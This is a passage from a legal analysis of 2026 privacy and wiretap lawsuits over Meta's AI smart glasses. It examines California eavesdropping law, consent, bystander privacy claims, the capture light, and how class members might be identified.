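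The distinction could matter a great deal for the recordings the annotators described. A live AI session uses the microphone as well as the camera, so a clip from one could include a private conversation, while a photo of someone's bank card would not. A person in a silent clip may still have a claim for invasion of privacy but would have difficulty claiming wiretapping.

### Was Meta the other party?

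Meta's simplest defense is that people who say "Hey Meta" are talking to Meta. A company cannot secretly intercept a message that someone deliberately sent to it.

That defense works well for the wearer's question itself. Canady might reply that wearers thought they were talking to software and did not know a worker might listen later. This is a reasonable complaint about what Meta told people, but it does not make Meta an outsider to the exchange.

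The defense is much weaker for speech that nobody addressed to Meta. In *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), software had copied people's requests to other websites and sent the copies to Facebook. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook did not become a party to those communications by secretly receiving copies. Similarly, a friend who tells a wearer about a divorce is talking to the wearer, not to Meta, even if the microphone picks it up.

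Even if Meta were a party to a confidential conversation, it could violate section 632 by secretly recording it. Meta would need everyone's consent or would have to show that the conversation was not confidential.

### A tool or a third party

Meta can rephrase its argument by saying that the glasses are the wearer's recording device and that Meta only supplies the service behind them. Courts have spent several years considering a similar question about companies that record or transcribe calls for other businesses.

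Suppose a customer calls a pizza restaurant and an outside company's software listens to the call. Under one approach, the software is like a tape recorder that belongs to the restaurant, which is a party to the call. The usual example is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), which was about software that recorded visits to a website. Under the other approach, the outside company is an eavesdropper if it can use what it hears for its own purposes, which a tape recorder cannot do.

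*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) adopted the broader approach. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies that used Google's AI to transcribe calls and suggest replies to their staff. They sued Google under section 631. Google said that its terms prevented it from training its AI on the calls without the companies' permission. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its AI, and they did not have to allege that it had done so.

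Six months later, another judge in the same district ruled similarly. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes a lawsuit by Eliza Taylor, who called Domino's to order a pizza. ConverseNow, which provides AI assistants to restaurants, allegedly intercepted and recorded her call. The court refused to dismiss her claims under sections 631 and 632.

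The plaintiffs suing Meta have an advantage over the callers in *Ambriz*. Meta reserves the right in its policies to use the assistant's recordings to improve its AI, so the plaintiffs do not have to infer what it could do with them. A judge who required proof that Meta actually used the recordings could also consider its admission that contractors review some of the material to improve the product.

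Meta would reply that the section does not mention what a company is capable of doing, and that many ordinary services could misuse the data they handle. This is a fair criticism of the *Ambriz* test. If capability alone is enough, a company that keeps a promise never to use recordings could be treated like one that uses every recording it receives. But the criticism does not help Meta much here, since Meta has made no such promise about the assistant.

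AI note-taking tools raise a question even closer to the one about the glasses. These tools join an online meeting at one participant's request and record everyone else. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, a man without an Otter account alleged that the company's note-taker had recorded him in a meeting and that Otter used such recordings to train its AI. He is in much the same position as the wearer's friend, because someone else chose the product and the company dealt mainly with that person.

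Rulings on AI tools and wiretap law have so far leaned toward plaintiffs. In a May 2026 review of six months of decisions, Holland & Knight (2026) concluded that "many – but importantly, not all" had favored them. The firm also noted several new suits over tools outside customer call centers. Most of the rulings came on motions to dismiss, before the judges had heard any evidence. Federal trial judges do not have to follow one another's rulings, so Judge Chen could reject *Ambriz*.

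### Did the wearer make the recording?

Meta can also argue that it did not record anyone. It sold a device, and the wearer chose when to switch it on and where to point it. This is a strong defense for gallery captures, provided they stay on the wearer's phone, as Meta says they do. A wearer who secretly films a friend and keeps the video may have broken the law without Meta's involvement.

This defense is less convincing when the wearer uses the assistant, because Meta receives the sound, turns it into text and stores the result. A jury rejected a somewhat similar defense in *Frasco v. Flo Health*. Women who used Flo, a period-tracking app, sued Meta over software that Flo's developers had built into the app. The software sent Meta coded records of what users had entered about their periods and pregnancies. Meta said its rules prohibited developers from sending it sensitive health information.

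In August 2025, a San Francisco jury found that Meta had violated section 632 by using an electronic device to intentionally eavesdrop on or record the users' communications without their consent. The jury found Meta liable even though the developers had chosen to install the software.

*Dressing old laws in class-action suits*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, discusses Meta's terms-of-use defense and an expected appeal. An appeals court might question whether tapping answers into an app is what lawmakers meant by "confidential communication" in 1967. A spoken conversation in someone's home fits that phrase much better.

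The Flo verdict supports a claim by the wearer's friend more than one by the wearer. Flo's users were communicating with Flo when Meta also received their information, much as a friend is talking to the wearer when the glasses record the conversation. A wearer who asks the assistant a question is communicating with Meta directly.

The plaintiffs also have to prove intent, which may be harder than it was in *Flo*. In *People v. Superior Court (Smith)* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that recording a confidential conversation is intentional if the person wants to record one or is substantially certain of doing so. Someone who leaves a tape recorder running and happens to record a private conversation might not have the required intent.

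Meta presumably does not want to record friends talking in the background, but it knows that this happens, because its voice notice describes background speech as part of a voice interaction. With millions of pairs in use, Meta can be practically certain that some of this speech is confidential, though it cannot know this about any particular recording. The California claims could depend on whether near-certainty about the recordings as a whole is enough. *Smith* does not settle that question because it concerned a single recording.

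### What the wearer agreed to

Meta's other main defense is consent. Wearers accept Meta's terms when they set up the glasses, and those terms allow the company to use recordings from the assistant. The judge in the voiceprint case has called such terms "controlling".

Courts ask whether the person agreed to the particular practice. In *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook users had consented to tracking on other websites, including health sites, because Facebook's policies described the tracking. The same court was more demanding in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024). Google's general privacy policy described the data it collected, but a notice for its Chrome browser suggested that Google would not receive some of that data unless users turned on syncing. The court said consent depended on what a reasonable user would understand from reading the documents, and sent the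 case back to a lower court.

*Calhoun* helps the wearers because Meta, too, paired broad permissions with reassuring statements. A wearer who read that "you're in control of your data and content" might reasonably have understood the policy's permissions more narrowly.

Consent can still defeat these cases early. In April 2026, a federal judge in Northern California rejected claims that food banks had let an outside company collect information about people seeking help through their websites. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) reports that the judge found the plaintiffs had consented to the company receiving their information. The claims failed even though the data allegedly included details of disability and financial hardship.

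Agreeing to let Meta "improve products" probably doesn't, on its own, mean agreeing to let a contractor watch the footage. Many people would imagine engineers counting errors or software processing large amounts of data. But Meta also tells users in its AI terms, in a passage that *Canady v. Meta Platforms* quotes, that its review of their interactions "can be automated or manual (human)".

Canady objects that this passage does not explain that Meta will send audiovisual recordings to third parties. He has a point about the recordings, because the passage refers to conversations and messages, and a user might not think of a live AI session as either. His point about third parties is weaker, because companies normally act through other people, and a contractor who reviews clips on Meta's instructions is arguably doing Meta's own review. Meta's position would be weaker if Sama had been free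 to use the clips for itself.

Meta said that it took steps to remove identifying information from images. Someone who agreed to human review of pictures with hidden faces did not necessarily agree to review of pictures that showed their face. The blurring failures that annotators described could therefore weaken Meta's consent defense as well as its advertising.

Consent must also come before the recording. That creates a problem for Meta with owners who set up their glasses before it changed its rules for voice recordings in April 2025. Meta emailed owners at the time, and people can accept new terms by continuing to use a service after clear notice. But in *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a delivery driver to updated terms because Amazon had not shown that its email gave him adequate notice of them. Meta would need to produce its own email and show that the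 wording gave owners adequate notice.

Any consent wearers gave covers only themselves. A federal court could treat the wearer's consent as enough for a conversation with a friend, but section 632 requires the friend's consent too. Meta can argue that the circumstances imply the friend's consent, for example because the friend saw the glasses and kept talking.

### Recordings without "Hey Meta"

In its defenses, Meta assumes that the wearer meant to use the assistant. In October 2026, owners of the glasses reported finding ordinary conversations in their voice logs, saved as audio and text even though nobody had used the wake phrase. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) reports that one owner saw this on three pairs after a software update, with the setting for follow-up questions turned off. The white light sometimes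 came on while the owner was speaking normally. Meta said the issue "has been resolved" but did not explain the cause.

On 19 October, a Californian who had bought his glasses in Sacramento sued Meta under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in *Subia v. Meta Platforms*. *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reports that he wore the glasses daily and had conversations with doctors, relatives and banks. He alleges that the glasses recorded several of his communications, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

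If those allegations are true, Meta cannot easily claim to have been the intended recipient, because nobody was speaking to it. The wearer would also be a victim of the recording rather than the person who made it. Because the recordings contain speech, the problem with silent video does not arise.

Proving intent is difficult because a software fault does not look like a decision to eavesdrop. The plaintiffs could respond by citing *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* (2020), in which people complained that Google's voice assistant had recorded them after mistakenly detecting its wake phrase. The judge accepted that an interception can be intentional if a company knows about a defect that causes it and does nothing to fix it. So it matters when Meta learned about the October problem and how quickly it acted.

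Meta's policy of deleting recordings from false wakes is evidence that it tries to limit the harm, but also that it has known for some time that the glasses record people by mistake. Meta might argue that wearers who read about false wakes in its voice notice accepted the risk. But accepting that a device sometimes makes mistakes is fairly weak consent to having one's medical appointments recorded, and people talking to the wearer have probably never seen the notice.

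### A question in a California kitchen

Suppose Ana is wearing the glasses in her kitchen in Oakland while her friend Ben tells her about the results of his biopsy. Ana looks at some vegetables on the counter and asks, "Hey Meta, what can I cook with these?" Ben keeps talking, so the glasses send Meta a photo of the vegetables and a recording of both voices.

| Requirement | Ana's question | Ben's news |
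|---|---|---|
| A communication the Wiretap Act protects | Yes | Yes, if he reasonably expects that nobody is intercepting it |
| Acquired with a device as it happens | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional | Yes | Disputed |
| Consent of one party (Wiretap Act) | Yes | Probably, from Ana |
| Read in transit by an outsider (section 631) | No, because Meta is the recipient | Disputed |
| Confidential (section 632) | Doubtful | Probably, at least until he hears "Hey Meta" |
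| Consent of every party (section 632) | Probably | No, unless Ben's conduct implies it |

Ana has a weak claim under these laws because she spoke to Meta on purpose, and the terms she accepted allow Meta to keep and review what she said. She might still have a claim that Meta misled her when it sold her the glasses.

Ben's federal claim is only slightly better. Meta was not a party to his conversation with Ana, but Ana was, and she turned on the microphone. If she knew that it would pick up Ben's voice, her consent probably makes the interception lawful. Ben could argue that she agreed only to send her own question. If that argument failed, he would need to show that Meta made the recording in order to commit a crime or tort.

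Ben's best chance is under Section 632. News about a biopsy, told to a friend in her home, is about as confidential as a conversation gets, and nobody asked him whether Meta could record it. Meta's best reply is that he heard Ana say "Hey Meta" and should have realized that the glasses were listening. That argument could work for anything he said after a pause, but it is less persuasive for the rest of a sentence he had already begun. He also may not have known that the assistant keeps background speech.

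Ben must also show that Meta, rather than Ana, recorded him, and that it did so intentionally. The *Flo* verdict helps him argue that Meta did the recording. To prove intent, he would probably have to persuade the court that Meta's general knowledge of background recording is enough. Under section 631, he would cite *Ambriz* to argue that Meta is an outsider rather than a tool Ana used, like a tape recorder, but he would also need to show that Meta learned what he said while the recording was in transit.

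The photo adds nothing to either person's claim, because it shows some vegetables and has no sound. Even a photo of Ben crying would probably fall outside section 632 under *Drennan*.

An annotator who listens to the clip a month later has not intercepted anything, though for Ben this may be the worst part. The review could count as an unlawful use or disclosure under the Wiretap Act if the original recording was illegal. It could also help Ben show that Meta wanted the recording for its own purposes. But if Ana's consent made the recording lawful under federal law, the later review would not change that.

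Ben's case would be much harder if the kitchen were in New York. New York generally allows a recording if one participant consents, so he would need a court to apply California law on the ground that Meta has its headquarters in California. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's rule to calls that a company had recorded in Georgia, but it did so to protect Californians. Canady, who lives in New York and relies on CIPA, is asking a court to apply California law to protect someone who lives outside the state.

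## Whether people caught on camera had their privacy invaded

Wiretap laws do little to protect people who appear in a silent photo. California has two broader claims that cover pictures as well as conversations: the tort of intrusion upon seclusion and the right to privacy in the state constitution. Wearers can bring both, but bystanders probably need them more because they didn't buy the glasses or accept any terms.

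The strength of a bystander's privacy claim depends mostly on where they were filmed. Someone filmed undressing at home has a strong claim if the footage reached Meta and a worker watched it, while someone filmed crossing the street has a very weak one, even though nobody asked either person's permission.

### Being seen, being recorded and being used

The plaintiffs' central argument in the August complaint is that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has still not agreed to what Meta does next, "because Defendants have made no effort to disclose these practices to bystanders" (quoted by Hong). Hecht Partners made part of this argument earlier in another case, writing in the *Kimber v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026), filed on 16 March, that family members, guests and children "never meaningfully consented" to being recorded.

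A person can agree separately to being seen, being filmed and having Meta use the footage. A woman at a café accepts that the people at her table can see her. If she says yes when a friend wearing the glasses asks to film her, she also agrees to be recorded, but she has not said whether Meta may keep the footage, show it to a contractor or use it to improve its AI.

Even if she gave the first two kinds of consent, the plaintiffs' argument works if they show that the third is separate and that nobody obtained it. California courts have distinguished between kinds of consent before. In *Miller v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1986), a television crew followed paramedics into the apartment of a man who was having a fatal heart attack. An appeals court let his widow sue because needing paramedics did not amount to inviting in a camera crew. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999),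 which arose from the same hidden filming of telephone psychics as *Sussman*, the state's Supreme Court held that an employee could object to a hidden camera even though his coworkers could see and hear him.

Those cases distinguish being seen from being recorded. The plaintiffs also have to distinguish being recorded from what happens to the recording afterwards. Their best support for that is the official ballot argument from 1972, when California voters added privacy to the state constitution. According to that argument, the change would stop businesses from "misusing information gathered for one purpose in order to serve other purposes". Showing an annotator a video that a friend recorded at dinner fits that description well.

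Photographing strangers without their permission is usually legal, so a lack of consent alone does not make something an invasion of privacy. Bystanders' lack of consent is a good answer if Meta says they agreed, but they must first show that Meta did something the law treats as an invasion.

The plaintiffs also overstate when they write, in a line Dupré quotes, that "no bystanders anywhere had any opportunity" to consent. Some bystanders own the glasses themselves and have accepted Meta's terms. Others may have read about the workers in Nairobi and agreed to be filmed anyway. Such people are probably few, but Meta can use them to argue that consent has to be examined person by person.

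### What the two claims require

Intrusion upon seclusion in California requires that the defendant intentionally intruded into a private place, conversation or matter, and did so in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The state's Supreme Court set out this test in *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998), explaining that gaining unwanted access to data about someone can be enough, even if nobody publishes it.

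The constitutional claim has three elements, which come from *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), a case about drug tests for college athletes:

- a legally protected privacy interest, such as control over sensitive information
- a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances
- a serious invasion of that privacy

The court held that people can bring this claim against private organizations as well as the government. A defendant can still win by showing that the invasion served an important competing interest. The plaintiff can reply that a less intrusive method would have worked.

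Federal judges often consider the two claims together. In the Facebook tracking case, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the users had a reasonable expectation of privacy and whether the intrusion was highly offensive.

Neither claim requires an interception, so a worker who watches a stored clip of a stranger undressing could be intruding on that person's privacy. If the worker was following Meta's instructions, Meta would have difficulty arguing that the act was someone else's.

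A bystander may not have to prove that anyone watched them. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office that two women shared, to catch whoever was viewing pornography on a computer there at night. The camera never recorded the women, but the California Supreme Court found that the home had intruded on their privacy. The women lost because the intrusion was not serious enough. The home had a good reason for the camera, aimed it narrowly, ran it outside their working hours and gave very few people access to it. Meta also has a legitimate purpose, but it collects far more material from far more places.

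### Private places and public ones

Someone in public usually cannot object to being looked at or photographed. In *Gill v. Hearst Publishing* (1953), a couple sued over a picture of them sitting affectionately at a stand in a Los Angeles market. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim because they had shown themselves to everyone there.

Recording a conversation may invade someone's privacy even in a public place. In *Shulman*, a television cameraman filmed the rescue of a woman trapped in a wrecked car beside a highway. The court said she could not reasonably expect cameras to stay away from the accident scene. But the nurse treating her was wearing a small microphone, and the court left it to a jury to decide whether recording their conversation, and later filming inside the rescue helicopter, was an intrusion. People often say things to the person in front of them that they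 would not say to a camera, and the nurse's microphone makes this one of the closest older cases to the glasses.

Barnes & Thornburg describes a woman named Kim who talked about her employer and family to a man on a beach, without knowing that his glasses were recording. A stranger could see her there without invading her privacy. It is harder to call their conversation public, although a jury might think people take some risk when they confide in a stranger.

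People have a very strong expectation of privacy at home or in a changing room, but the plaintiffs still have to show that the intrusion was highly offensive. Courts consider how intimate the material was, how the defendant obtained it and why. In *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), a shop asked customers for their ZIP codes and used them to find home addresses for its mailing list. A California appeals court called this "routine commercial behavior" and rejected the privacy claim.

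Meta seems to be preparing a similar defense. Its spokesperson told Hong that reviewing data from the assistant "works the same way as many other companies". That is probably true of human review in general, but a common practice can be offensive when the material is intimate enough. According to MLex, the plaintiffs now also allege that Meta's "face anonymization" does not work and that workers who raised concerns were fired. If they can prove that Meta knew about repeated failures and kept sending the footage, a jury would be much less likely to see the practice as routine.

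Meta can also argue that the assistant is valuable. In its 2025 paper on bystanders, Meta gives the example of a person with a visual impairment asking where in a room they left their keys. A court would probably accept this as an important interest. But the assistant can find the keys without Meta keeping the picture or showing it to anyone. Meta needs to defend the review separately, as a way to improve later answers, and explain why it could not leave out pictures of people or ask permission first.

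### What a jury decided about Google

In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found Google liable on both of these claims in *Rodriguez v. Google*. The plaintiffs had turned off a setting called Web & App Activity, but Google kept receiving data about what they did in other companies' apps through Google software that the developers had built in. Google argued that it had explained its practices and that the data did not identify anyone by name.

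The jury awarded about $425.7 million to a class of some 98 million people, or roughly $4.34 each. The plaintiffs had asked for more than $31 billion. Jurors rejected a third claim, under a California computer-access law, and awarded no punitive damages. Google said after the verdict that it would appeal. In January 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to make Google give up another $2.36 billion in profits or change its practices. He also rejected Google's request to dissolve the class.

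The verdict is encouraging for the Bartone plaintiffs because the data in that case was ordinary. If jurors found it highly offensive for Google to record what people did in apps, another jury could easily feel the same about footage from a bedroom.

But Google's users had a switch and had turned it off, so jurors may have been reacting mainly to a company that ignored a choice it had offered. Bystanders have no such switch. The plaintiffs can argue this makes Meta's conduct worse, since bystanders never had a chance to refuse, while Meta can argue it did not override anyone's decision. The Google case probably helps bystanders more as evidence of what jurors consider offensive than as a close factual match.

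### What the capture light signals

Meta makes one promise to bystanders. In an introduction to the technology on its website, Meta writes that "a visible light" on the front of the glasses "signals when recording, ensuring bystander privacy".

When the wearer captures something for the gallery, the light blinks briefly for a photo and continuously for a video. It has no off switch for these captures, according to questions and answers Meta published in July 2026. On the Ray-Ban Meta glasses launched in 2023, the light also signals when the wearer uses the camera to ask the assistant something, because the way they were built makes it signal every use of the camera, according to Meta's 2025 paper. On later models, the light can stay off during AI use.

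| Use of the camera | Light on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta | Light on later models | May Meta use the images to improve its AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery capture | Blinks | Blinks | No, unless the wearer shares them |
| AI use | Comes on | Off | Yes |

On the later models, the light comes on for pictures that Meta says it does not train on and stays off for those it may use for training. A bystander can tell from the light whether the wearer is saving pictures to the camera roll, but not whether the glasses are taking pictures for Meta's AI. On the 2023 model, a bystander cannot tell the two uses apart by the light.

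Meta says it leaves the light off because people might stop noticing it if it blinked during every exchange with the assistant, and then miss the occasions when someone was filming them to keep or share the video. Meta also argues that a wearer who wants a menu translated does not intend to save a picture of the restaurant.

People do start to ignore warning signals they see too often, but Meta is considering only what the wearer intends to do with the picture. Meta may keep the picture too, and a bystander could reasonably care more about that than about whether the wearer saves it. A second light in another color could signal AI use without making the white one less meaningful.

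Even a light that came on every time would not tell anyone about AI training. A blinking light suggests that a camera is on, but nobody could infer from it that a company may store the image or that a worker in another country may label it. In August 2026, Meta put up a billboard in Los Angeles to explain the light, with the line "The light lets everyone around you know when you do." *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) gives the full slogan, which is about capturing "the moment" and does not mention AI.

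### Covering the light

Meta has spent much of 2026 trying to stop wearers from hiding the recording light. Since the 2023 model, the camera has not worked if the glasses detect that something is blocking the light. Some people responded by drilling out or destroying the light. In July 2026, Meta announced an update that disables the camera when the glasses detect such damage. It also said it would remove advertisements for tampering services and might sue the people who sell those services.

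Wearers found another way around the check by starting a video and then covering the light. On 27 August, Meta announced that the camera would now stop if someone covered the light while recording. Kuo points out that Meta has not said how often the glasses check the light, so they may still record for a moment after it is covered. Engadget had reported earlier that month that a two-dollar sticker could block the light without the glasses detecting it.

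These safeguards help against people who secretly film strangers for social media, but they don't protect a bystander in a photo taken by the assistant on a newer pair, because the light is already off. Much of the anger about "perv glasses", a term Clarkson mentioned to Hong, is also about secret filming. The covert videos behind that name are mostly gallery captures that the wearer posts online, whereas the August argument is about what Meta does with footage from the assistant.

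The light could be even less informative on future glasses. In July, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing prototypes that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that executives had discussed leaving the light off while these features were running. The plans could change, and Meta reportedly would not store the raw footage.

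### Do people notice it?

Meta says it did "significant testing" to make the light visible in daylight, but gives no results. It did enlarge the light from 0.9 millimeters on Ray-Ban Stories to 2 millimeters on the Ray-Ban Meta. If those figures are diameters, the new light has nearly five times the area. In 2021, the Irish and Italian data protection regulators complained that Facebook had not shown that it properly tested the original light in the field.

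The BBC interviewed women whom men had secretly filmed with Meta's glasses, and none of them had noticed the recording light, according to Barnes & Thornburg. A video of one of the women, a 21-year-old named Dilara, included her phone number and reached 1.3 million views on TikTok. The interviews are good evidence that the light can fail badly, but they don't show how often people miss it, because women who noticed the light and walked away would not have ended up in such videos. Some of the men may also have covered the light.

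Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, according to critics, some people cannot see the light well in daytime or do not know what it means. An experiment with laptop cameras suggests this worry is reasonable. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee, Egelman and colleagues turned on the webcam light while people worked. Only 45% noticed it while using the computer, and 5% while doing a task on paper in front of it. These figures are not estimates for the glasses, because a blinking light on someone's face may attract more attention than a steady one above a screen. But Meta itself compares its light to a laptop camera's, arguing that people will find it familiar.

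Meta rejected a loud shutter sound as impractical because people at a distance would not hear it. Kuo describes an Apple patent application that would make a recording signal harder to defeat by using a secure microphone to check that the device has played its recording sound. A patent application is far from a working product, but this one could help plaintiffs argue that Meta had alternatives to a light.

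### Who should ask for consent?

Meta generally says that the wearer is responsible for using the glasses lawfully and considerately. On its privacy page, it advises people not to film anything they would not film with a phone. Putting responsibility on the wearer makes practical sense because the wearer is in the room and can ask a friend for permission, while Meta does not know who is there.

As with the wiretap claims, this answer is convincing for gallery captures, because a company that sells a camera is not normally responsible for every picture taken with it.

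Meta leaves it to wearers to get consent from the people they film. Even a considerate wearer can get a friend's permission to film but not informed consent to AI use. For that, the wearer would have to explain whether Meta will keep the picture, for how long and who might look at it. Meta does not tell wearers this about any particular picture, and American wearers cannot opt out on a friend's behalf.

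Meta can fairly reply that AI chatbots raise the same problem, because people send them photos of friends, relatives and strangers every day. If a person in such a photo can sue because nobody asked them whether it could be used for training, almost every company that offers an AI assistant could face the same claim.

The plaintiffs could answer that a phone user picks a photo and can see who is in it before sending it. A wearer can say "Hey Meta, look and..." to have the assistant take a photo for its answer, according to a Meta help page, and that photo never appears in the wearer's gallery, so the wearer can't check who was in the background. This difference seems more likely to help people caught in private places than people on a busy street, who would have little claim whether the photo came from a phone or the glasses.

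### Four people in front of the glasses

Any privacy claim by people caught on camera would be against Meta if the glasses sent it the pictures or video during AI use, but against the wearer if the recording never left the wearer's phone.

| Person | Expectation of privacy | Consent to Meta's later use | Highly offensive? | Claim against Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by on the street | Low | None | Unlikely | Weak |
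| A stranger in a changing room | Very high | None | Likely | Strong if she can prove intent |
| A spouse undressing near glasses on a bedside table | Very high | None | Likely, especially if a worker watched | Strong if Meta received and used the clip |
| A friend who saw the light and agreed | Lower, but not zero | Probably none | Depends on what Meta received | Uncertain |

A passer-by is filmed while a tourist asks the glasses' assistant about a church. She is visible to everyone there, appears for a moment and says nothing. She could borrow the plaintiffs' phrase "mass amalgamation" of data and argue that Meta collects street scenes on a scale no tourist could match. But Meta has collected a little about many people, not necessarily much about her. Her claim would be stronger if Meta could link her appearances over time, or if the footage revealed something sensitive, such as a visit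 to an addiction clinic.

In the changing room, a shopper asks her glasses' assistant about a jacket while another customer undresses behind her. The customer had good reason to expect privacy, and she would have seen no light if the glasses were a newer pair. Meta's best defense is that it did not choose the room or know what the camera would show. The customer can reply that Meta knew it was receiving such pictures, at least after the workers described them to the Swedish reporters. This raises the same question about intent as Ben's claim about the kitchen conversation. Her case would be simpler if a reviewer had recognized what the picture showed and Meta had kept using it.

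The spouse of a glasses owner resembles the woman a worker described seeing in a bedroom clip. Living with someone who owns the glasses does not mean agreeing to be filmed while undressing. If her husband had forgotten to turn the glasses off, it is not clear that he agreed to the recording either. Most of the arguments about public places and implied consent therefore do not apply to her.

Whether the light was blinking would be useful evidence in her case. If the husband had a newer pair and the light was blinking, the glasses were probably recording an ordinary video, which Meta says its reviewers cannot see unless the wearer shares it. If the light was off, live AI is a more likely explanation. The light on a 2023 pair would not distinguish between the two, but Meta's records might. The records could also show whether he later shared the clip with the assistant, which would make him partly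 responsible.

The friend is closest to the person in the August complaint. She has a good argument that she agreed to be filmed but not to have the video annotated. On a newer pair, though, the light she saw was for a gallery capture, so Meta should not have the video unless the wearer later shared it with the assistant. The plaintiffs' example fits a 2023 pair better, because she might have seen the light and agreed while the glasses were already sending images to Meta.

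She also has to persuade a jury that the later use was highly offensive. She seems unlikely to succeed if Meta received a few seconds of her blowing out birthday candles, but she has a much better chance if a stranger listened to her talking about a miscarriage. Her consent argument is equally good in both situations, so the content of the recording would probably decide the case.

The same tests apply to wearers. A man whose glasses recorded him in the bathroom had as much reason to expect privacy as his wife did, and Meta had told him that he was in control. But Meta can argue that he consented by accepting its terms, a defense it lacks against his wife, who never accepted them.

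### Finding the bystanders without scanning faces

The *Rodriguez* class was relatively easy to describe because Google had records of which account holders had turned off the setting. No such record exists for bystanders. Meta should be able to connect a recording with the account that sent it, but that account belongs to the wearer rather than the person filmed.

Face matching is the obvious way to find people who were caught on camera. Someone who thought they had been recorded could submit a photo, and software could compare it with the faces in Meta's stored images. The software would also have to measure the faces of everyone else in those images, including people who never joined the lawsuit and would object to the search. The plaintiffs would be asking Meta to search millions of people's faces, which is more intrusive than most of what they are complaining about.

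It would also make mistakes. Suppose Meta had 10 million stored faces and the software wrongly matched two different people only once in a million comparisons. A search for one claimant would produce, on average,

10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

false matches. Someone would then have to look at those pictures to find the real one, if there was one, and so another stranger would be reviewing private footage.

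If Meta's software blurred a face properly and Meta kept only the blurred copy, nobody could match the face. The search would work best for people whose faces Meta had failed to hide. They may have the strongest claims, but a class of people found this way would leave out someone whose naked body was visible below a well-blurred face.

Meta told reporters that it had explored face recognition for the glasses for a different purpose, identifying people the wearer already knows, but had not put the feature into active development, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026). The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that two parents and their children have already sued over unreleased face recognition software tied to the glasses. While that case is under way, it would be awkward for privacy lawyers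 to request a court-ordered search of everyone's faces.

There are less intrusive ways to find some bystanders. Wearers could name the people they live with, and a spouse could then ask Meta to search for recordings from one account on particular dates. A guest who remembers a party could request a similar search with the host's help. These methods would favor relatives and friends, who often have better claims because they were more likely to be filmed at home. They would miss almost every passer-by and probably the stranger in the changing room, who does not know whose glasses made the recording.

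The Ninth Circuit held in *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017) that plaintiffs do not have to prove at the outset that they have a practical way to identify every class member. The shoppers in that case were unlikely to have kept receipts for cooking oil, but shoppers usually know what they bought, while many bystanders would not know whether Meta has a recording of them. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* describes the proposed class as people who were "unwittingly recorded".

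## Other lawsuits and official inquiries over the glasses

In 2026, people filed at least a dozen other lawsuits over Meta's glasses or software meant for the glasses. Most raise much the same issues as Bartone. A September suit about face recognition is the easiest to confuse with Bartone, but it concerns photos that people posted on Facebook and Instagram.

| Case | Who is suing | Data | Use they object to | Main law |
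|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartone | Buyers, wearers and bystanders | Footage and sound from the glasses | Human review and AI training | Consumer, product liability and privacy law |
| Other March suits | Buyers and wearers | The same | The same | Advertising law in some, wiretap law in others |
| Burman (state court, March) | A consumer | The same | The same | Intrusion upon seclusion, breach of contract, unjust enrichment |
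| The faceprint suit (September) | Two parents and their children | Facebook and Instagram photos | Face recognition and image generation | Illinois biometric law, California publicity and privacy law |
| Subia (October) | An owner of the glasses | Conversations recorded without "Hey Meta" | Recording them at all | CIPA |

### The March suits

*Meta AI “Smart” Glasses*, a list kept by the consumer watchdog Truth in Advertising, has eight suits from March in the Northern District of California, including Bartone. It omits Beltran, Burman and Koshari, the last brought by a man who was given his glasses. The table covers all of these suits except Koshari.

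| Suit | Filed in 2026 | Is Sama a defendant? | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartone | 4 March | No | 19 plaintiffs by 26 March |
| Tittl | 8 March | No | One Californian, suing over the "designed for privacy" slogan |
| Burman | 9 March | No | Los Angeles County Superior Court |
| Tejada | March | Yes | Earliest of the suits here against Sama |
| Canady | 11 March | No | Wiretap claims |
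| Stearns | 13 March | Yes | Alleges a hidden commercial purpose |
| Levian | March | No | Twelve plaintiffs |
| Kimber | 16 March | No | Three plaintiffs |
| Beltran | 16 March | Yes | Three plaintiffs from three states, with wiretap claims |
| Boylett | 19 March | No | One plaintiff, same law firm as Kimber |

The suits differ more in emphasis than in facts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026) describes Canady as a wiretapping case, and Law360's *Tittl v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) describes Tittl as mainly about advertising. The *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that the glasses served "an entirely different purpose" from the advertised one, which was to capture private material for profit. That claim is harder to prove because, although Meta plainly benefits from the recordings,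 the glasses also work as a camera.

The *Boylett v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) came closest to the later bystander claims. Boylett's lawyers wrote that each new pair sold increased the exposure of family members, guests, children and bystanders, but the suit is about what consumers believed when they bought the glasses.

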